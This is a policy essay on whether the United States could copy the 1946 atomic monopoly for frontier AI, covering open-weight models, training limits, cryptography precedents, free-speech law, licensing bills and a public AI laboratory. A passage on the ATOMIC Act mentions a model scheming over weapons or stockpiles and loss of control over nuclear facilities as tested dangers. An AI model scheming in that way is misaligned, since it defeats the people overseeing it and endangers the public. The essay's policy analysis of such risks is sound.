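Training a frontier AI model requires scarce equipment, but anyone who has the weights can copy them with almost no equipment and run them on rented chips. Developers have also published many of their methods. DeepSeek cut its costs partly by activating only 37 billion of its model's 671 billion parameters at each step, and Grogan notes that public technical reports describe this and its other main savings.

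The latest measurement of the gap is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. For each leading model with public weights, it finds the day when a commercially available closed model first reached the same score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Ergo has the same score on a general index as Claude Fable 5, which the government took off the market worldwide in June. Amazon, whose warning reportedly prompted that action, published Ergo's weights on 1 December. The equal scores don't mean that the two models are equally good at hacking or equally easy to misuse. But within six months of the government's most forceful intervention in AI, anyone could download a model of about the same general ability, and no export control can get those copies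 back.

Other estimates put the open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. Raschka also leaves out models that American companies have trained but not released. But even a one-year lead would be much shorter than the four years the United States had with the bomb.

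Chips are the best reason to think the lead could grow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Chinese developers make up for some of this gap through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A state monopoly that stopped selling access to its models would make distillation even harder, but it would also send foreign customers and their money to the Chinese developers.

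An American state monopoly would also have to exclude many Chinese rivals, not just one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

### What a monopoly would have to forbid

A US monopoly on frontier AI modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have to ban private training above a certain size, foreign hosting, open release and the publication of important methods.

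A limit on training has to be a number, such as total arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that many in three months, so few organizations could reach the threshold, and their data centers would be hard to hide.

The chip limit would soon be too high, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement fell by two thirds a year, close to past estimates for language models, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. About 1,100 chips could then do what had taken 30,000, and smugglers already move larger batches than that. Congress would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered universities and ordinary companies. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physical limits prevented reductions nearly that large.

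The ban on producing fissionable material abroad is a precedent for dealing with foreign hosting. Congress could forbid American companies and citizens to train frontier models in other countries or help anyone else do so, but it could not forbid a company in Paris or Hangzhou to train one. To keep Americans from using that company's model over the internet, the government would have to block foreign websites, as China does.

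The government could easily stop open releases of future American models, because only a few companies have anything important to release. But the weights of Chinese models are already on computers across the United States. The government could order American websites to remove them and make it a crime to keep a copy, but this would immediately make offenders of many businesses and researchers, and people abroad would still have the files. Released models also keep their capabilities after better ones appear, so a monopoly that started now could not remove any danger they already pose.

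A ban on publishing methods would affect the most people. A secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have to separate dangerous AI research from harmless computer science, but an improvement that makes training cheaper usually helps a hospital's model as much as a weapon maker's. The law would also bind only Americans, who might be forbidden to discuss a technique that a laboratory in Beijing had just published.

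### How the government lost control of cryptography

The closest American precedent for such a ban is cryptography, the science of secret codes. After the Second World War the National Security Agency (NSA) employed most of the country's experts, and almost nobody else published serious work on the subject. That changed in the 1970s, when banks and other businesses needed to protect data on computers. IBM developed a cipher for them, and the government adopted a version of it as a public standard in 1977, after the NSA had persuaded IBM to shorten the key, which made the cipher easier to break.

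It had less influence over professors. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA after their initials. British government mathematicians had already made both discoveries in the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but this didn't stop others from making the same discoveries independently.

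American officials tried several ways to regain control of cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting papers on the subject might break arms export law. On legal advice, Hellman presented his students' work himself. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders on two private inventions, one by a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew both within months after protests. The same year, the Justice Department advised that requiring a license to publish private research on cryptography would be unconstitutional. The NSA then settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent it their papers before publication, and it seldom asked for changes.

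Export controls on encryption lasted longer. In the early 1990s American companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had written a strong encryption program called PGP, which spread around the world after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors with stronger products, and these complaints helped loosen the rules by 2000.

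The PGP precedent lends support to the view that a monopoly on AI knowledge would fail, but it is less useful for predicting who can train a frontier model. A graduate student could write an encryption program on a home computer, whereas training the best AI models takes data centers that only a few organizations can afford. Running a model from published weights is much more like using PGP.

The government still relies on voluntary disclosure. In late November 2026 Anthropic published a possible attack on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company first shared the result with outside cryptographers and the US government. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies said that more than one AI company had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes now in use. Officials got this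 warning without a secrecy law, but they depended on the companies choosing to give it.

### Free speech

The fight over cryptography also produced the court rulings that matter most for AI. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it without an export license. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. An appeals panel ruled for him too, but its decision never became binding. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also treated source code as speech, but said judges could consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

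Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, since engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but probably doesn't protect the weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks, so weights are more like compiled code that only a machine uses. This seems right, although a developer could reply that a language model's purpose is to produce text that people want to read.

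Mark and Scher expect the most trouble over classifying research. The government would sometimes have to stop people from publishing, which courts call prior restraint and presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. As Mark and Scher read the case, the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

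A court has applied this standard only once to atomic secrets that a private citizen had worked out. In 1979 a federal judge blocked The Progressive, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped the case. So no appeals court has decided whether born-classified rules can bind someone who never had access to government secrets.

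The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government would struggle because nobody had yet shown that AI could cause destruction on that scale. The government has more evidence now, including Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. But it would still need to show that a particular paper was dangerous, and most AI papers describe small technical improvements.

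Licensing the release of models would be much easier to defend than a state monopoly. Mark and Scher think courts would accept licensing if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals and made the government justify a refusal. They rely partly on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress bar a charity from teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes. Preventing AI-assisted biological weapons would probably be at least as good a reason. But they warn that an outright ban on development would come closer to a classic prior restraint if judges decided that AI was speech. A state monopoly would impose such a ban on everyone except the government.

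Congress would also have to act quickly. Recent Supreme Court decisions require clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates something this important. After an agency drafts a rule, the usual White House reviews and public comment can take about eight months, according to Mark and Scher. By Raschka's measure, Chinese open models catch up in less than half that time, so Congress would need to exempt an AI agency from much of the normal procedure.

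### A monopoly on the largest training runs

Supporters of a monopoly can reply that most of these bans are unnecessary. The government could reserve only the few largest training runs for itself, much as the 1946 Act made an exception for small research facilities. Researchers could still publish, and small companies could still train small models. The law would regulate the use of enormous machines, which judges are less likely to regard as speech.

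A monopoly on training runs above a set computing limit is the most workable kind. It could keep Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from building a frontier model outside government control, which would address Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive powerful enough to overthrow the state. The law would have to count all the computing that goes into a model, because developers now get much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it work longer on each problem. Otherwise a company could download a Chinese model and improve it without doing a run over the limit.

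A state monopoly would do much less to exclude China. The government would own the best American models, but Chinese developers would follow several months behind and give their weights away. A lead of a few months is worth having if the government uses it, for example, to fix software flaws before everyone has a model that can find them. But the government could get the same lead without buying the private developers, by making them delay their releases. The lead would also shrink if a single state developer worked more slowly than the competing companies it replaced.

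Chip controls could lengthen the lead. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, so Washington would need help from governments whose companies it was trying to exclude. The United States similarly excluded Britain from its nuclear program in 1946, and Britain responded by building its own bomb.

A lasting monopoly would probably require China's consent as well. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, then three years from its first test, refused to give up its program while only the Americans had the bomb. China is only months behind in AI, so it would have even less reason to stop.

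## Which parts of the 1946 system could be applied to AI

In 1954 Congress ended parts of the atomic monopoly. It let companies own power reactors under license but kept the secrecy rules and, for another ten years, government ownership of the fuel. A government that can't get a monopoly on AI could likewise adopt only some parts of the 1946 system. The parts that applied to private companies and people from the start should carry over to AI more easily than those that worked because the state already owned nearly everything.

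| Part of the atomic system | Did it depend on the state having built the technology? | AI version | Whose property it would affect | Nearest existing or proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership of the key material | Yes, in practice | Federal title to all advanced AI chips | Cloud companies and their lenders | Export licenses for chips |
| Ban on private production | Mostly | Only the state may train frontier models | Developers and their investors | A bill to ban superintelligence |
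| Licenses, from 1954 | No | Approval before a developer releases a model | Developers, who would keep their companies | Three bills in Congress |
| Personnel clearance | No | Background checks for staff with access to model weights | Nobody's, though some staff could lose their jobs | Checks on nuclear plant workers |
| Contractor operation | Yes, for plants that already exist | A developer runs government data centers | Nobody's, if the government builds new ones | The Energy Department's laboratories |
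| Civilian commission and joint committee | Only where the commission was an owner | An AI regulator and a committee of Congress | Nobody's | Proposals from two senators |
| Compulsory patent licenses and a compensation board | No | Forced licensing of patents and perhaps trade secrets | Developers and inventors | The government's existing right to use any patent |
| State project beside private ones | No | A government laboratory trains its own frontier model | Nobody's, apart from competition for chips | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission |

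### Chips and the ban on private production

The AEC could take title to all fissionable material because hardly any existed outside government plants. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which is scarce, hard to make and necessary for training a frontier model. But cloud companies, or the lenders and lessors behind them, own most of the advanced chips in the United States. A law that gave the government title to those chips would be an enormous taking of private property. It would affect Amazon, Google and Microsoft more than Anthropic, which mostly rents its chips.

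Chips would also be poorly suited to stockpiling. Plutonium from 1945 would still work in a bomb today, but a chip loses much of its value within a few years as faster ones come out. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, noted in his 2024 essay *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the Department of Energy had traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD were starting to release new AI chips every year.

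The 1946 Act's license requirement for sales of privately owned uranium ore is a better model. Chip exports are already licensed in much the same way. If Congress extended licensing to domestic sales, owners would keep their chips, but someone would have to count them.

Keeping track of every AI chip is hard. In early December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he had counted every chip the company shipped to one customer, Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware that chips were reaching China through Megaspeed. The records of atomic material had gaps too. In 1965, a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

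The ban on private production did little harm in 1946 because no company had entered the business yet. The same ban on frontier AI would close some of the most valuable companies in the world. Congress could get closer to the 1946 timing by banning something that nobody has built yet. The September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do this by banning superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). In a letter to the two rivals for his party's Senate leadership, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control (Hickenlooper, 2026).

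A ban of this kind would leave existing products on the market. Investors would lose profits they had hoped for, but courts seldom make the government compensate them when it only regulates. Unlike the 1946 Act, which reserved production for the AEC, the ban would not create a state monopoly, because Sanders wants to stop superintelligence altogether.

### Licenses and testing

Companies wanted to enter atomic energy well before the law allowed it. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that during 1950 private firms had expressed interest in financing, building and running reactors that would make both power and plutonium. The Commission agreed to study how they might do so. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the ban with licenses. A company needed a permit to build a power reactor and a second approval, lasting up to forty years, to run it. Anyone whose interests were at stake could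 demand a hearing.

Licenses leave property with its owners, whether the state or private firms developed the technology. Atomic licenses had extra force because the AEC owned the fuel that reactors needed. An AI regulator would have no such leverage over a developer. It would have to rely on fines, court orders and perhaps cloud companies willing to shut down the developer's servers.

The 1954 Act also lets the regulator suspend licenses, take back nuclear material or order the operation of a private reactor once Congress has declared a war or national emergency. The government must pay just compensation for any damage. A similar clause in an AI law would let officials direct a developer in a crisis without buying it. The president would also not have to act without a statute, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

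#### The ATOMIC Act

The ATOMIC Act, proposed by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, draws more directly on the atomic system than any other AI bill. Under the act, the Energy Department's national laboratories would test the largest models for nuclear dangers before release, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). It would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in five years or used a very large amount of computing. The bill defines advanced AI as anything trained with more than 10^26 operations.

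The dangers on its list include help with acquiring a nuclear weapon, loss of control over nuclear facilities, and scheming by a model involving weapons or stockpiles. It also includes generating restricted data, the category Congress created in 1946. A chatbot that worked out a weapon design from published physics could therefore cause an "AI nuclear incident" even if no secret document had leaked.

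Only people who know the secrets can test for this properly, so the weapons laboratories are the obvious place to do it. They have some practice, because Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency on such tests since 2024. But KSL's report on the bill describes no power to refuse a release. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, said of the testing, "That's not putting guardrails on it." The bill would make a voluntary practice compulsory for one kind of danger, but developers would still decide whether to release their models.

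#### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

By December 2026 members of Congress had produced three broader bills. Representative Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act with Maloy and Jacobs. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

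MONITOR is closest in form to the 1954 Act because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the model.

SAFE would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the developer released it or began using it internally, and the model would have to meet federal safety standards. Nuclear plants have had similar on-site federal inspectors since the late 1970s. Testing before internal use matters because a developer's best model may do months of research before any customer sees it.

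The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors but set no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's first version went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. That July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by size. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also be assessed by licensed "independent verification organizations".

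These verifiers would judge whether a developer had done enough about catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its risks. A verifier could lose its license if it became too close to the industry, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. This would partly answer the complaint about the September accord that nobody audits the auditors.

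The July text sensibly counts the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. But it lets the official in charge raise the computing threshold and not lower it, so as training methods improved, the law would miss a growing number of dangerous models unless Congress amended it.

SAFE goes furthest toward limiting development itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions that nobody intended. Congress did roughly the opposite for reactors in 1957, when it capped what the industry would owe after an accident and promised up to $500 million of public money.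 Companies and insurers would not have taken the risk otherwise, whereas AI developers have needed no such encouragement.

Hashim and colleagues see SAFE's timetable as its weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The best Chinese open model is only about three months behind today's leading models, so Chinese developers could catch up with them long before the main rules applied.

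Supporters of licensing disagree about whether the government should do the testing itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats testing by either CAISI or private verifiers as a strong option. Government evaluators have fewer commercial ties to the developers, but private verifiers can pay more for people with the right skills. FRONTIER's July text bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still pays the auditor.

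President Trump's June order rejected licensing and, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, shortened the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30. But by October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. A statute would therefore replace an informal practice with written rules, a smaller step than introducing licenses to a free market.

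Congress may pass a bill other than these three. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, whereas SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto what they pass, and SAFE is so far the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

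### Personnel clearance

The 1946 Act's background investigations covered private employees as well as government ones, so security clearance did not require state ownership. But the clearance system relied on the government having secrets to protect, and the main secrets in AI belong to the developers.

Requiring full security clearance would shut out too many foreign AI researchers, but nuclear power plants use a milder check. Anyone who wants unescorted access to a plant's sensitive areas must pass identity and criminal record checks and a psychological assessment, and colleagues must report worrying behavior afterward. The plant's owner runs the program under federal rules, which do not require American citizenship. An AI version could cover the fairly small number of people who can copy weights or change a model's training. It would fit easily into the safety plans under FRONTIER, which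 must already explain how a developer protects its weights from theft.

Officials could use security clearances to punish people for their opinions. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, after hearings that dwelt on his left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department canceled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. An AI researcher who had criticized the government might reasonably fear similar treatment, so the law should let people appeal clearance decisions to someone outside the agency.

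### Government plants and private operators

By 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission was expanding the use of contractors that had begun during the war. It described bringing a large and growing part of industry into the program as one of its main aims. It was advertising for contractors when it wrote this, but its building plans support the claim. In November 1950 it announced that DuPont would design, build and run a new nuclear materials plant on 200,000 acres in South Carolina. The next month it announced Union Carbide's uranium enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky.

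Private capital paid for some of what these plants needed. The Kentucky plant needed a huge amount of electricity, so five utilities formed a company to build a power station with their own money and supply half of the electricity, while the Tennessee Valley Authority supplied the rest. The AEC also had authority to have its orders for scarce materials filled before other customers' orders.

The Atomic Energy Commission's contracts divided financial risk differently for different kinds of work. The commission bought ore concentrates at a price per unit, paid a lump sum for some construction and research, and reimbursed the costs of companies that ran its plants and laboratories. It could change the terms as it learned more. For example, Phillips Petroleum agreed to run a new test reactor in Idaho in return for reimbursement of its costs, under a contract that provided for considering a fixed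 price after the reactor had been operating for some time.

An AI agency could divide work in much the same way. Nobody can predict how much a new training method will cost or whether it will succeed, so a developer would want the government to cover its costs. Running a finished model for federal offices is more predictable and would suit a fixed price.

Poneman rejects a "Manhattan Project" for AI because the technology is in private hands, but he thinks the Energy Department, which grew out of the original project, could still serve AI. When he wrote, the department had about 14,000 federal officials supervising more than 95,000 contractor employees, or about one for every seven, compared with roughly one for every ten in 1947. Companies and universities run its 17 national laboratories, which have decades of experience protecting nuclear secrets and had built three of the world's fastest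 supercomputers.

His best example is the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps rival companies develop new reactors while keeping each company's designs secret from the others. AI developers might accept similar help with tests that involve classified information. They need the supercomputers less, because their own data centers are much larger. The department's promise of confidentiality would have to cover model weights, which, unlike a reactor, could be stolen.

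Poneman proposes cooperation in which developers keep their property. Under full contractor operation, the government would instead own the data centers and the weights, and a company such as Anthropic would supply the managers and researchers. This would avoid the limits on federal salaries, but it would not satisfy researchers who object to working for the government at all.

Contractor operation of a developer's existing models would require the government to buy them, with all the costs of a takeover, while new data centers would require only a willing contractor. That contractor would be selling competing models to the public, a conflict of interest that General Electric did not have at Hanford. The government would need to stop it from assigning its best people to its own products and from quietly using publicly funded discoveries in them. The wartime patent rules often let contractors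 use their inventions outside atomic energy. Such rules would not work well for AI, since the government's model and the commercial one might use the same methods for the same tasks.

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Paducah and the South Carolina site, for AI data centers that private companies would build. The government provides the land but the companies own the machines, which reverses the arrangement under contractor operation.

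The government could keep more control by reserving rights in advance, as it did at Paducah. It had sold most of the land around a wartime explosives works there, but the deeds to 1,000 acres of it included a right to repurchase. When the AEC needed the land in 1950, it got those acres back easily. A lease for an AI data center could give the government a similar option to buy the building or reserve some of its capacity. The company would know the terms before investing, so exercising the option later would not be expropriation.

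### A commission and a committee of Congress

The AEC was both an owner and a regulator. Its five members needed Senate confirmation, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Ownership made sense because the commission had plants to run. An AI commission without any plants would be an ordinary regulator, which Congress could create without taking anyone's property.

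In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both develop nuclear technology and regulate its safety. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the rest to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department. If the government ever owned an AI developer, it would have the same reason to keep the safety regulator separate from the start.

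None of the three bills would recreate the AEC. Each puts the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary the president can fire. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the White House's task force, which makes it even less like the 1946 design. A commission with members from both parties would be harder to use against a company that had offended the president. But it would also be slower, and Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies.

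The 1946 Act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. All atomic energy bills went to this committee, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Much of that information was classified, so members could not share it with the public or most of their colleagues.

Two senators now want a similar committee for AI. Hickenlooper proposes a Senate select committee that would complement the existing committees. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland replied with a plan for a bipartisan committee of both houses, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He would also have existing committees increase their oversight of AI companies. The atomic committee's power came mainly from its sole control over atomic energy bills, and neither proposal appears to give the new committee the same control over AI bills.

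The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy built up expertise, but it became a champion of nuclear power and was slow to press the Atomic Energy Commission about safety. Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee on AI could have the same kind of specialist staff and right to secret information, but it may be best for other committees to keep some authority over AI. This part of the 1946 system would be among the easiest to copy, because Congress can reorganize itself without anyone else's consent.

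### Patents and compensation

Compulsory licensing was designed for private inventions, so it should in principle suit AI better than most of the 1946 Act. A Patent Compensation Board of AEC employees heard claims for payment, and a dissatisfied owner could go to court. One claim concerned a method of slowing neutrons that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had discovered in Rome in 1934, without American government funding, and had patented in the United States. The government settled for about $300,000 in 1953, years after it had used the method to make plutonium.

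Under a law dating from 1910, the federal government can already use any American patent without the owner's permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. The 1946 Act went further by letting other private licensees use the invention. An AI version could, for instance, require a developer to license a patented safety technique to all its competitors.

AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so compulsory licensing would have to cover trade secrets to matter much, and the compensation would be high. A specialized board to set that compensation could still be useful, because ordinary courts have little experience in pricing model weights. Its members should be independent of the agency that has to pay, unlike those of the 1946 board, who worked for it.

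### A new state-built AI project

Congress could also fund a government laboratory to train frontier models without taking anything from private developers, which could carry on as before. The government would own this laboratory, as it owned the atomic bomb program in 1946, because it would have paid for the chips, the buildings and the training.

Paying for the work would not by itself give the government title to everything. Under standard federal contracts, the government usually gets broad rights to use what a contractor produces, while the contractor may keep ownership. Officials would need to write the contracts as Roosevelt's patent lawyers eventually did, so that the weights, the training records and any important inventions belonged to the government from the beginning. The contracts should also cover the model the project started from. If a developer licensed its weights to save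 the laboratory a few years of work, the two sides could easily argue over who owned the improved version.

Some governments already build models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and published its weights, training data and methods. The model was far from the frontier, but it showed that public institutions can train a large model and keep control of the whole process.

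The closest American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Energy Department is to combine its laboratories' computers and scientific data into one platform and use it to train models for research. In October 2025, the department had announced a supercomputer with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips for its Argonne laboratory. That many chips would have been enough to train a leading model a year or two earlier. But the mission is meant to speed up science, with private AI developers as partners, and the department has not set out to compete with them.

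A serious competitor would cost much more. Anthropic's $70 billion computing bill for its first year as a listed company is almost nine times the Energy Department's annual science budget when Poneman wrote. But half of Anthropic would cost $1.1 trillion, enough to pay a bill of that size for more than fifteen years. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for the state project, since a buyer of Anthropic would get a working company with revenue, and the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

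Congress has approved such sums quickly when frightened. In December 1950, with Chinese troops fighting Americans in Korea, Truman asked for $1.05 billion for new atomic plants. A month later Congress approved slightly more than that, over half of what the entire wartime project had cost.

Money would not guarantee a good model. The laboratory would have to hire from developers that pay in shares, and Meta's experience suggests that expensive recruits don't necessarily make a leading team. If the laboratory started from nothing, it might spend its first years catching up. It would probably do better to license an existing model and focus on work that companies neglect, such as defending public infrastructure or testing safety methods that bring in no revenue.

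The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent for a public AI laboratory. The American government and its foreign partners began the project in 1990, and in 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish first. The public laboratories sped up, and the two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000. Because the public side had released its data throughout, nobody could own the whole genome by winning the race. A public AI laboratory could prevent a private monopoly in the same way if it published its models. If the models were too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would still give the government a supplier that could not refuse its orders, but the public would gain less.

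Competition is also the main argument against the idea. A new rival with access to the Treasury might make private developers hurry and cut corners on safety, and might persuade China that it had to hurry too. If the laboratory could put its chip orders ahead of other customers', as the AEC did with scarce materials, private developers would face delays.

The laboratory would also need a separate regulator. FRONTIER's July text excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so its safety rules might not cover a government model. Unless Congress changed that, officials would judge the safety of their own work, as the AEC did with its bomb tests.
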